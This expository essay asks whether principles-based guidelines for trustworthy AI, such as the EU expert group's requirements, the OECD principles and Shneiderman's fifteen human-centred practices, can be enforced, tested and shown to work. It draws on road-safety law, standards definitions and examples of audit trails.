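# Whether principles-based guidelines for trustworthy AI can be enforced and their effects measured

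## What are principles-based guidelines, and what would it take for them to work?

A principles-based guideline for artificial intelligence (AI) is a document in which an organisation sets out broad aims for AI systems, such as safety, fairness or transparency, and leaves the people who build and run those systems to work out what the aims require in each case. Companies, governments, professional societies and campaign groups have published many such documents since about 2016, most of them voluntary. Critics object that the guidelines aren't binding, that outsiders cannot test whether a company has followed them, and that nobody has shown they change anything. A guideline could be open to one of these objections but not another.

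### Principles, rules, standards and statutes

Suppose a town wants drivers to slow down near a school. It can post a limit of 50 km/h, or it can require people to "drive with reasonable care". The posted limit is a rule. The town settled its content before anyone drove down the street, and an officer with a radar gun needs little judgement to recognise a breach. "Reasonable care" is a principle: it names what drivers should achieve and leaves open what they should do, so somebody has to decide what it demanded on a wet evening with children on the pavement. The driver decides first, and a judge may decide again later. For Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, this timing is the heart of the matter, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and courts give the open-ended kind of law its content afterwards. (Lawyers call the open-ended kind a "standard", an awkward word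 here because engineers use it for something else. "Principle" avoids the clash.)

Neither rules nor principles are better in general. A 50 km/h limit penalizes a careful driver doing 52 on an empty road at dawn but not a careless one doing 48 in fog. A "reasonable care" standard treats both drivers correctly, but requires an argument about each.

A technical standard is a detailed specification, often with test methods, that experts and companies agree on through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. Firms follow it because customers expect it, or because a contract or law refers to it. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and people have to obey it even if its wording is loose.

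Guidelines therefore differ from statutes in legal force, while principles differ from rules in precision, and force and precision can vary independently. A criminal law can require something as vague as "reasonable care", and a company can voluntarily commit to something as precise as a speed limit. Arguments about AI ethics often confuse the two, although a vague guideline needs more precise wording and a voluntary one needs someone to enforce it.

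### How AI guidelines multiplied

In the best early census, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of ETH Zurich (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 of them, including Google and SAP in 2018, and government agencies had issued 18. Most of the rest came from universities, intergovernmental bodies, professional societies and charities, along with one federation of trade unions and one political party. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had produced its own. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) also gave a total of "at least 84" initiatives.

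Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents into eleven principles. None of the eleven appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution, bodily integrity |
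| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

The numbers overstate how much the organisations agreed, because they used the same words for different things (see the right-hand column). Some of those that called for transparency wanted developers to publish source code, while others wanted them to disclose that they were using AI or how much they had invested in it. Jobin and colleagues also found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while private companies mostly proposed technical solutions. A firm and its regulator could therefore both endorse "transparency" without agreeing on what the firm should do.

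Two documents from the spring of 2019 carried more official weight than the rest. One came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission had appointed, with ethicists, lawyers, machine-learning researchers and trade unionists among its members. The group put out a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group named seven requirements that a system should meet to count as trustworthy:

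- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety, including accuracy and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong
- privacy and data governance, which extends to the quality of the data
- transparency, including explanations suited to the people concerned
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, with access for people with disabilities
- the well-being of society and the environment, future generations included
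- accountability, including audits and redress for people harmed

The seven requirements were voluntary, despite their name. European legislators later described them in the preamble to the EU AI Act, the Union's statute on AI, as "non-binding ethical principles" and distinguished them from the Act's legally binding requirements.

Even so, Stix (2021) reports in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the Commission used the seven as the basis for the legal duties it first proposed for high-risk AI systems. A voluntary guideline can thus matter as the basis for a law, even if no company follows it in the meantime. The expert group's influence seems to have been unusual. Stix found that clear shifts in government policy traceable to a particular set of principles were "few and far between", though most of the principles were then less than two years old and governments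 move slowly.

The other document came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May, the first standard on AI that governments had agreed among themselves. It contains five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
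- respect for the law, for human rights and for democratic values, with fairness and privacy among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's text a month later. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and 2024, and it now has 47 adherents. They have made a political commitment and are expected to do their best to meet it, but they have no legal obligation. The wording is also open to interpretation. AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks, for instance, and developers have to judge what that means, much as drivers have to judge what "reasonable care" requires.

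Human-centred AI is the branch of this movement meant to turn principles into practice. Its best-known advocate is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can aim for a great deal of both automation and human control, although many people assume that more of one must mean less of the other. A surgical robot, for example, can let the surgeon make finer incisions than an unaided hand could. Shneiderman tied this idea to the goal of "reliable, safe and trustworthy" systems and, later in 2020, to fifteen recommendations for software teams, the organisations that employ them and the wider industry. Shneiderman later put the number of policy documents on responsible AI at more than 400, and thought that engineers with a deadline and a small budget needed more practical guidance. Xu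 (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook for the field, still holds that human-centred AI must link philosophical principles to working methods. Shneiderman's guidelines have a better chance than most of answering the critics because they name practices as well as aims.

### Three tests

Saying that a guideline "works" can mean three things. A guideline is enforceable if some body can find a breach and impose a consequence for it. It is testable if independent assessors, given the same evidence, would usually agree on whether someone has met it. It is effective if following it leads to better results than would have occurred otherwise. Each property needs its own kind of evidence. A list of fines doesn't show whether two inspectors would agree, and neither fines nor agreement shows whether anyone is safer. Road safety again supplies well-documented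 cases in which a rule has some of these properties but not others.

Montana once had a speed law with no number in it. Drivers had to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, the brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the road surface and the view ahead. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) concerned a man whom a highway patrolman had stopped in March 1996 for driving a nearly new sports car at 85 miles per hour (137 km/h) on a dry and almost empty road. Two juries convicted him. The state could enforce the duty but could not say what it was. The patrolman thought 85 was too fast but offered no opinion on what speed would have been right. A judge asked the attorney general at what speed a driver could be sure of staying within the law in a new car on a clear day, with a dry road and light traffic. He could not name one, and replied that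 it depended, ultimately on the discretion of whichever officer was on duty. About 190 officers patrolled the roads, with no guidelines on what speed was too fast.

On appeal, the court struck down that part of the law as too vague for a criminal penalty, because ordinary drivers could not know when they were breaking it. Numerical limits soon returned, and by May 1999 the maximum on interstate highways was 75 miles per hour, according to Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*. The judges still accepted some broad language. They pointed out that prosecutors could use the laws against careless and reckless driving when a motorist lost control or put other people in danger. Those laws don't set numerical limits either, but in such cases a court can consider more than the driver's speed.

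In AI ethics, it is more common to have a test without enforcement. Under the heading of transparency, the EU expert group asked that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This is easy to check for a customer-service chatbot, because two assessors who open the chat window will nearly always agree on whether it carries a notice. The group later turned all seven of its requirements into a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which it published in July 2020 after a pilot that, by Stix's account, included 50 day-long interviews with companies. The European Commission describes the list as a self-assessment tool for developers and deployers who want to put the requirements into practice. A firm that ignores the list faces no penalty under the guidelines, even if it would have failed an item that is easy to check.

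Compulsory vehicle inspections have both a test and a means of enforcement. A mechanic checks the car against a list, and if it fails, the owner has to repair it or stop driving it. New Jersey ended its safety inspections in 2010. In *It's No Accident*, Hoagland and Woolley studied the effect using traffic fatality data from 2000 to 2015. They used synthetic control, which combines data from other states to closely match New Jersey's record before the change, then compares the two records afterwards. They found no significant increase in the frequency or severity of accidents due to car failure. This suggests that New Jersey had been enforcing a well-defined duty that no longer did any detectable good, perhaps because cars had become more reliable since the state introduced it.

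Collin (2026), however, in testimony to the Vermont legislature, called the wider research on inspections and crash rates inconclusive. Some studies suggest a slight reduction, but many other differences between states make the effect hard to isolate. A finding of "no significant increase" also cannot rule out a small benefit. States have inspected cars for decades, with published criteria and real penalties, and researchers still disagree about whether inspections prevent crashes.

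### Process and outcome measures

The inspection dispute is about the difference between process measures and outcome measures. A process measure records whether someone carried out a practice, such as how many cars were inspected last year or whether a company audited its hiring software. An outcome measure records the effects on people or systems, such as how many crashes were due to brake failure or how often the software rejected qualified applicants. New Jersey could not have learned anything about crashes from its inspection figures alone, even if they had been perfect every year.

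Process measures are understandably popular because they are available immediately, the organisation controls them, and people rarely dispute whether something like a meeting took place. They are adequate where separate research has already tied the practice to the result, but otherwise they show only that the activity took place. For example, a health service can judge a measles campaign by counting vaccinations because earlier studies established that the vaccine prevents measles.

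Outcome measures get closer to what matters but are harder to interpret. Serious failures are rare, may come to light years later, and have many causes. In Montana, support for fixed speed limits grew after 265 people died on the state's highways in 1997, the worst year since the early 1980s, as Deseret News reported. The death count alone cannot show how many of those people would have lived under a numerical limit, because traffic, weather and drinking also vary from year to year. Hoagland and Woolley's figures are informative about inspections because they compare New Jersey with an estimate of what would have happened there without the change. Showing that a guideline is effective requires a comparison of that kind, in addition to an outcome worth measuring.

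The OECD was aware of this problem. Its Recommendation urges governments to adopt "outcome-based approaches" and to develop internationally comparable indicators to assess progress in implementing the principles. The OECD's five-year review in 2024 concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation, that it had spread widely and that it remained relevant. These conclusions concern uptake and do not show whether AI systems harmed fewer people in the adhering countries than they would have without the Recommendation.

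## How do the human-centred guidelines define reliability, safety and trustworthiness?

In the 2020 paper that laid the groundwork for the human-centred guidelines, Shneiderman ties reliability, safety and trustworthiness to the work of three different groups of people. Engineers make a system reliable, managers make it safe, and outside reviewers make it trustworthy. This differs from the usual meaning of "reliable", which describes how a machine behaves, such as a scanner that gives the right reading 999 times in 1,000.

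### Three goals and three groups of people

Reliability comes from technical practices. A software team keeps audit trails so that it can study failures and near misses, much as crash investigators study a flight recorder. It runs widely accepted benchmark tests and continues to check its data for errors and bias as the system moves into new settings.

Safety comes from management. Leaders commit to it, invite staff to report problems, set up internal boards to review failures and near misses, and publish accounts of what went wrong. These habits build a safety culture, an organisation's shared way of noticing, reporting and correcting dangers.

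In Shneiderman's guidelines, trustworthiness comes from independent oversight by bodies such as professional societies that write standards, government regulators, groups that certify products, accounting firms that audit companies, and insurers that pay for failures. His fifteen recommendations follow the same three-part plan.

The abstract of a talk Shneiderman gave at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, refers to "trusted, reliable, and safe" systems. The 2020 paper instead uses "trustworthy", which he calls "the stronger term" because people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. For example, he argues that Tesla's name "Autopilot" suggests the car can do more than it can, and may lead drivers to pay less attention.

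His account of oversight still relies on the weaker idea, though. It begins with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who described trust as arising in a community of "regular, honest, and cooperative behavior", and concludes that respected outside bodies can raise trust. This explains why a certificate makes people confident, but the certificate can show that a product deserves confidence only if the reviewers are also good at finding faults.

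### Automation and control as separate scales

The definitions are part of a larger argument about design. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation, which engineers still cite. At level 1 the computer offers no help and the person decides everything. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto its planned action, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The scale has only one dimension, so a designer can add automation only by reducing human control. The six levels that car makers use to describe self-driving follow the same pattern. Sheridan later remarked, with some concern, that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

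Shneiderman rates automation and human control on two separate scales instead of placing them on a single line. A phone camera scores high on both, because its automation doesn't take control away from the photographer. The camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the photographer frames the shot and decides when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can tap the person's face to refocus.

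The two scales create four quadrants. To show how they can guide a single product, he works through devices that give painkillers to patients who are recovering from surgery or have severe cancer:

| Human control | Automation | Everyday examples | Pain-relief design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals |
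| Low | High | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers | A machine chooses doses using the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| High | Low | Cycling, playing the piano, baking | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within fixed limits |
| High | High | Phone cameras | The patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a suitable dose, and hospital staff monitor the pump |

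The drip bag does not adjust the dose to the patient's pain. The sensor-driven machine does adjust the dose, but its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger lets patients request a dose when they hurt, but they might take too much, so the pump locks for 6 to 10 minutes between doses and caps the total over one to four hours.

He recommends a design that keeps the trigger and adds machine learning to set the dose according to the patient and the disease. The pump also gives patients the reasons for limits on their medication. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with power cuts and other failures, review the audit trails and collect data for the next model.

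In this example, patients with the plain trigger control the size of the dose, how often they get one and the total, up to the safety limits. In the recommended design, software chooses the dose, so patients have arguably lost some control while the staff in the control centre have gained some. Whether "human control" has increased depends on which humans count and what they need to control, and the scales have no units that could settle this.

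Designers should often, but not always, aim for both high human control and high automation. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and a piano that played itself would not help someone learn to play. Shneiderman recommends the combination mainly for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing conditions. As people come to understand a task and standardise its setting, as they did with lift shafts, he accepts that the computer can do more of it.

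He places two danger zones at the outer edges of the diagram. One is excessive automation. His main example is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. The designers believed MCAS could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

The other danger is excessive human control, which lets people make deadly mistakes. Designers can prevent many of these with interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. A jet's reverse thrusters engage only once a gauge in the landing gear shows the plane is on the ground, and the door of a self-cleaning oven will not open above 600°F (about 315°C).

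### Definitions based on the system itself

Standards bodies define the same words by what a system does, whoever built it and however they went about it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint vocabularies for engineers. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) is the one that covers these terms:

| Term | Where it comes from in the human-centred guidelines | What it means in the ISO/IEC vocabulary |
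|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Sound technical practices by the software team | An item can do what is required of it "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions" |
| Safety | Management that builds a safety culture | The system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment" |
| Trustworthiness | Independent oversight | The "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" |

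*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts the ISO/IEC wording for reliability and safety. It treats being "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, so a system that often fails is not trustworthy, however many outsiders have reviewed it. NIST also describes how developers can make a system safer, in the sense it defines, by designing responsibly, giving clear information to the organisations that deploy the system, and documenting risks using evidence from real incidents.

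ISO/IEC deliberately defined safety as a fact about the system. It took its definition from an older software standard that called safety an "expectation" about how a system would behave, and changed this to a "property of a system". Expectations can be wrong, and Shneiderman had the same concern when he replaced "trusted" with "trustworthy".

Somebody must specify the details these definitions leave open. A hospital might require a pain pump to deliver every dose within 5% of the set amount for 2,000 hours at room temperature. Anyone with the records can then say whether a pump was reliable. ERA's *Reliability*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, defines reliability in almost the same words and notes that engineers can calculate it from the failures they observe. Without the details, "as required" is about as open as "reasonable care". Whoever specifies them can also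 influence the answer. A company could call a chatbot safe "under defined conditions" that exclude use by children, even if many children use it. NIST accepts that choosing the measures and thresholds takes human judgement.

### Three cases where the definitions disagree

Suppose a team builds software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays. The team keeps complete audit trails, runs the standard benchmarks and tests for bias. The software still misses one tumour in three at the hospitals that buy it, because their scanners differ from those that produced the training images. The software is unreliable by the ISO/IEC definition, assuming the hospitals required better performance. Defining reliability as good technical practices would make it reliable, which is hard to accept.

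Shneiderman asks for continuous review as the setting changes, and in his conclusion he asks for "sound" practices, so he could reply that a team with such a poor product cannot have followed them. But if a high failure rate is enough to prove that the practices were unsound, then reliability is defined by the failure rate and not by the practices.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist wrote a dose calculator for colleagues. It has given correct answers for ten years, but nobody outside the hospital has examined it. It is reliable by the ISO/IEC definition. Colleagues who have checked thousands of its answers have excellent grounds for trusting it, but it isn't trustworthy in the human-centred sense because it lacks independent oversight. ISO/IEC's definition of trustworthiness is also fairly demanding here, because the calculator has to meet expectations "in a verifiable way". That calls for objective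 evidence, though a good log of past results might be enough. ISO/IEC therefore requires that someone could check the calculator, whereas the human-centred definition requires an outside body to do so.

Shneiderman blurs the requirement for independent oversight in one place. His list of structures that provide it includes companies with "proven capacity to build, operate, and maintain technology", which describes many firms that have a good record but no outside reviewer.

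The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shneiderman cites the agency as an example of oversight that builds trust, but also cites the crashes as disasters of excessive autonomy. If oversight makes a product trustworthy, the 737 MAX was trustworthy when it first crashed. Under the ISO/IEC definition of safety, however, it had been unsafe since it entered service because one faulty sensor could endanger everyone on board, so its certification was a mistake.

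He could answer that he asked for "well-designed" oversight and that this oversight was not well designed. That is reasonable, but it has the same problem as "sound" practices if the crashes are the only evidence of bad design. The case also weakens his reason for choosing the stronger term. Airlines and passengers trusted the 737 MAX partly because regulators had approved it. Showing that they were wrong to trust it requires a fact about the aircraft itself, and regulators can miss such facts.

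### In defence of defining goals by practices

The best argument for Shneiderman's practice-based definitions is that people can check practices before a system goes into use. At launch, a manufacturer can check whether its engineers keep audit trails, but it cannot observe how often its product will fail over the next ten years, and some disasters are so rare that there will never be much data on them. A definition based on failures describes what buyers should want but not what anyone should do to achieve it. Practices give specific people responsibilities, so investigators can ask after an accident who failed to meet theirs.

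AI systems and the conditions they operate in also change. Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks from people's searches, did well at first. Then search algorithms and users' habits shifted in ways its programmers had not anticipated, and Google eventually withdrew it. An accurate measure of its performance in the first season would soon have been out of date. A team that keeps checking its data may notice such a shift.

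The standards bodies accept part of this argument. NIST describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI as "inextricably tied to social and organizational behavior", and ISO/IEC applies the word "trustworthiness" to organisations as well as products. An organisation's properties are hard to separate from its practices. A trustworthy hospital, for example, is largely one whose staff wash their hands, count the surgical instruments and admit mistakes.

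Practices are therefore valuable both as a way of achieving reliability and as early evidence of it, but they are not the same thing as reliability. If they were, the answer to "Do audit trails make software more reliable?" would be "yes" by definition, and there would be no reason to investigate.

Shneiderman's three-part division makes most sense as a hypothesis that the practices he lists, carried out by the people he assigns them to, will produce systems that are reliable, safe and trustworthy in roughly the ISO/IEC sense. He introduces the lists as definitions, but he concludes that systems will be reliable "because of" sound technical practices, which sounds like a claim about cause and effect. He also assumes that people who use lifts and cameras already know when a device is reliable and safe in the ordinary sense. If the division is a hypothesis, the audit trail is a process measure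 and the failure rate an outcome measure, and researchers can test whether keeping audit trails reduces failures.

### What later work has done with the definitions

Shneiderman knew that his two scales lacked units. He called for research on "objective measures of the levels of control and autonomy", tied to a variety of tasks, and expected them to lead to better design discussions, guidelines and theories. Recent writers still tend to place systems on such scales by judgement, and they disagree. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for working with AI, gives a word processor with a spell-checker as an example of low automation and low control. Shneiderman had cited spell checking as a task that designers have shaped to preserve the user's control. His view seems better, since a writer can ignore every suggestion, but it may take an objective measure to settle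 the disagreement.

Later definitions have also widened the danger zones. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a chapter on keeping people in charge of AI, defines "excessive autonomy" as any combination of high autonomy and low human control. The chapter gives good reasons to worry about such systems, including that people may defer to the machine and that nobody may be clearly responsible for its errors. Taken literally, however, the definition includes airbags and pacemakers, which Shneiderman put in the same quadrant and considered legitimate. Xu similarly describes high control with low automation as "over-control", which would include playing the piano.

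Other researchers have tried to describe control more precisely. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) keeps two scales but changes what they represent. One is how far people hand over the work of making sense of information to AI, and the other is how hard they still have to think. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls Shneiderman's framework "programmatic" and proposes a process by which high automation and high control could coexist.

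Researchers also disagree about whether AI should be a tool or a teammate. Shneiderman rejects "teammate" outright. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, accepts collaboration with AI as long as people lead and make the final decisions. A measure of control suited to a tool, such as whether the user can stop it, may miss a lot when the AI also initiates actions.

The phrase "reliable, safe and trustworthy" has spread widely. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien (2026), for example, apply it to multilingual communication in *Human-Centered AI Language Technology (HCAILT)*. Later authors adopt the definitions behind the phrase less consistently, and often go back to describing the system. Xu repeats the three-part division and adds government regulation as a fourth level, but his own list of principles defines reliability as "consistent, predictable performance that humans can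 depend on" and safety as reducing the risk of harm, including psychological and social harm.

*Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the EU AI Act, calls a system trustworthy if people can properly oversee or control it, its level of automation is suitable, and it behaves fairly and respects people. This definition no longer includes outside review, and it adds human control, which Shneiderman treated as a separate matter.

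Some definitions do not explain the three terms. Xu quotes one from Desolda and others under which human-centred systems should be useful and usable "while being reliable, safe to use, and trustworthy". The definition covers user involvement in design at some length but does not specify what those three qualities require. Desolda, Esposito and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Designing and Evaluating Human-Centred AI Systems* that evaluators still lack rules of thumb tailored to such systems.

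*What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (Pyae, 2025) found no consensus on what "human-centred" means. Pyae collected 81 definitions of human-centred AI, reduced them to 26 attributes with the help of 15 experts, and asked 120 people who work with AI or study it to rate each attribute from 1 to 7. Neither reliability nor safety is among the 26, although both words appear in the descriptions of other attributes. "Human trust" is on the list, but refers to users' confidence in a system, the meaning Shneiderman had tried to move away from. "Human control" scored 5.38 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.45, a wider spread than any attribute ranked above it. Pyae recruited participants through email, social media and messaging apps, so the ratings may not represent the profession, but they suggest that people who broadly favour human control disagree about how much it matters.

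## Which practices do the guidelines recommend, and how specific are they?

*Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) presents all fifteen recommended practices on one page. Shneiderman explained them in a 31-page journal article the same month and summarised them in 2021 for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals.

Shneiderman took most of the practices from fields where mistakes have long been expensive or deadly, such as aviation, medicine and construction.

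### The fifteen practices

Practices 1 to 5 are for the team, 6 to 10 for the organisation and 11 to 15 for the industry. The last column suggests what an outsider could reasonably ask to see.

| Practice | Who should do what | Older model | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Audit trails and analysis tools | Engineers record what the system does; analysts study failures and near misses | Flight data recorders | Logs and the analysts' findings |
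| 2. Software engineering workflows | Engineers gather users' requirements, clean and label data, and look for errors and gaps | Conventional software projects | Requirements documents; a history of changes to the data |
| 3. Verification and validation testing | Engineers run many benchmark tasks, with separate data for each setting | Tests for certifying aircraft | Test plans and results, failures included |
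| 4. Bias testing | Engineers and affected groups check for gender, ethnic, racial and other biases | None named | Error rates for each group |
| 5. Explainable user interfaces | Designers let people explore the reasons for a decision | Interactive data displays | The interface; tests of whether users understood it |
| 6. Leadership commitment to safety | Leaders restate the commitment often and deal openly with failures | Hospital review meetings | Safety budgets; launches that leaders delayed |
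| 7. Hiring and training | Managers put safety in job advertisements and run training exercises | Safety work in fields such as health | Advertisements and training records |
| 8. Reporting of failures and near misses | Staff and users report problems; the organisation publishes reports | NASA's reporting system for aviation; the US system for harm from medicines | Incident reports and the responses to them |
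| 9. Internal review boards | Managers, staff and others meet monthly about failures and future plans | Hospital review boards | Minutes and recommendations |
| 10. Alignment with industry practice | The organisation joins standards groups and assesses its own processes | The Capability Maturity Model, a scale for how well a company manages software work | Standards adopted; assessment results |
| 11. Government regulation | Legislators and regulators set requirements | Rules on car safety and fuel efficiency | The law; inspectors' findings |
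| 12. External audits | Accounting firms review AI projects and recommend changes | Financial audits | The audit report and the company's reply |
| 13. Insurance | Insurers set conditions for cover and pay for failures | Insurance for buildings, factories and medicine | The policy and its exclusions |
| 14. Civil society | Charities and campaigners develop ideas and press companies to improve | None named | Published studies of products |
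| 15. Professional bodies and research institutes | Experts write standards and study failures | Engineering standards bodies | Membership, funding and published standards |

Insurers have long required people who want cover to follow building codes, which turn a broad aim into specific requirements for wiring, fire safety and structural strength. Shneiderman suggests that AI insurers could do the same. He cites *We Need a Building Code For Building Code*, a Communications of the ACM article in which the security researcher Carl Landwehr proposes a similar code aimed at the main sources of security flaws in software.

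His main example of civil society action is the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group. He credits it with getting large companies to reduce gender and racial bias in their face recognition products within two years.

Shneiderman wrote that he meant the fifteen practices "to provoke discussions" that could lead to validated and widely used practices, and he did not claim that anyone had already validated them for AI. On his project page he calls the engineering practices "proven", but he wants AI developers to adapt them, so the proof presumably comes from other kinds of software. Research Features, a magazine that summarised the full article, reported that each recommendation still needs research and testing, that no industry is likely to manage all fifteen, and that Shneiderman expects wide adoption to take decades.

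### Records, attitudes and institutions

Practices that leave a record are the easiest for an outsider to confirm a company has carried out. Audit trails, validation tests, bias tests, incident reports and review boards all leave records, and engineering workflows usually do too. Shneiderman even specifies that the review board should meet every month, so an assessor could ask for a year's minutes and check that there are twelve sets.

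However, a record of a test does not establish that the system passed. If a company tests its hiring software and finds that it rejects 30% of qualified men and 34% of qualified women, two assessors would agree that the company had tested for bias. They might disagree on whether the software passed, because the recommendation sets no acceptable gap and does not specify a measure of fairness. The company could also have compared only men and women, ignoring age or disability.

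Explainable interfaces raise a similar problem. Shneiderman endorses advice from the researchers Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal that users should be able to explore an explanation "until they are satisfied", but a satisfied user may still have misunderstood it. Research Features gives a better starting point for a test by describing a good explanation as one that helps people see how to change their behaviour or whether to challenge the decision. An assessor could show explanations to rejected mortgage applicants and count how many correctly name something that would have changed the result.

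The number of incident reports a company files is hard to interpret. A company that files 200 near-miss reports in a year may be more dangerous than one that files none, or it may just be more honest. If an assessor marked companies down for high numbers, staff would soon report less. It makes more sense to pick a few reports and ask what the company changed in response.

Leadership commitment is an attitude, so Shneiderman names visible signs of it. Some take little effort, since a chief executive can easily restate a commitment to safety every week and a personnel department can easily add the word "safety" to every job advertisement. He also says that a safety culture requires money and staff, which are harder to fake. An outsider could learn more from asking how many people work on safety, and whether they have ever delayed a launch, than from reading speeches.

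The industry practices have a different difficulty, because most of them are addressed to someone other than the developer. A software company can't be judged on "insurance companies compensate for AI failures" if no insurer offers a suitable policy. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), a proposal by Falco, Shneiderman and other specialists from several countries, explains what insurers lacked. Insurers need a standard set of expectations for a product, and none existed for highly automated systems. They also need to establish what caused an accident. In the proposal's example, a local garage repairs a self-driving car's flat tyre but throws off the car's sensors, and the car crashes. Without a record of who worked on the car, an insurer cannot easily tell whether the garage or the manufacturer should pay.

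Under the proposal, insurers could also enforce good practice by refusing to cover companies that lack risk assessments and logs. This is a little circular, since insurers would be waiting for standards that they are supposed to help bring about. Building insurers avoided this problem because they could refer to existing building codes.

External audit has the most developed plan of the industry practices. Falco and colleagues want auditors to turn laws, guidelines and best practices into "binary (compliant/non-compliant) audit rules", modelled on the accounting principles that US regulators imposed on listed companies in the 1970s. They acknowledged that nobody had yet written the specifications. Shneiderman co-authored the proposal, which suggests that he accepts the need for something more exact than the original fifteen recommendations. UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021), a report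 from Shneiderman's institute, quotes him as saying that the framework "will require testing and refinement".

### When does an audit trail pass?

"Keep an audit trail" is among the most concrete of the fifteen. Suppose a hospital buys the pain pump that Shneiderman recommends, in which the patient squeezes a trigger and software chooses the dose, and the manufacturer promises that it keeps an audit trail. An assessor who finds a log file on the pump's computer still needs more information to decide whether the promise has been kept. The assessor needs to know which events belong in the file, how long the hospital must keep the records, what stops people from altering them, who reads them and what the readers have to do.

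Shneiderman's recommended audit trail covers two kinds of record. His 2021 summary describes a "flight data recorder for every robot" that captures the machine's actions. Research Features describes the trail as also including a history of who designed, coded, tested and revised the system. A pump that logs every dose but not who updated its software fits only the first description. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose combining the two by recording each technical change with the name of whoever approved it or waived a requirement.

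Aviation rules specify in great detail what flight recorders must record. eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the US rule for airlines, lists 91 items, from altitude and airspeed to the force of the pilot's feet on the rudder pedals. Newly built airliners must record 88 of them, and Boeing 737s must record three more about the rudder system. The rule also sets how accurately and how often the recorder must take each measurement, and requires it to run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll.

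Flight recorder rules took decades to reach that level of detail. Larger aircraft began to carry recorders in 1958. In 1987 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to fit certain aircraft with digital recorders that tracked 6, 11 or 17 measurements, depending on the aircraft's age. The FAA later proposed a longer list after a series of recommendations from accident investigators. A vague first attempt at an AI audit trail is therefore excusable if people keep improving it.

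*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offers a draft standard that specifies records almost character by character, with ten characters for the date and twelve for the time. Yet the fields for operating data are nearly all optional, including those for the robot's movements, camera images, decisions and reasons for its decisions. A robot could fill in every required field by recording the time every two seconds and nothing about what it did. Winfield and colleagues clearly want more than that, and they had a reason to be flexible, since a robot without a camera has no images to store. The airline rule deals with the same problem by requiring certain measurements only "when an information source is installed", so an aircraft that has the sensor must record the data.

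AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, generate even more information that could be recorded. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists, among other things, incoming messages, software tool use, permission checks and changes to the agent's memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes plans the agent considered and rejected. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that neither current record-keeping rules for brokers nor the EU's logging duty for high-risk AI settles whether an agent's prompts and reasoning count as records.

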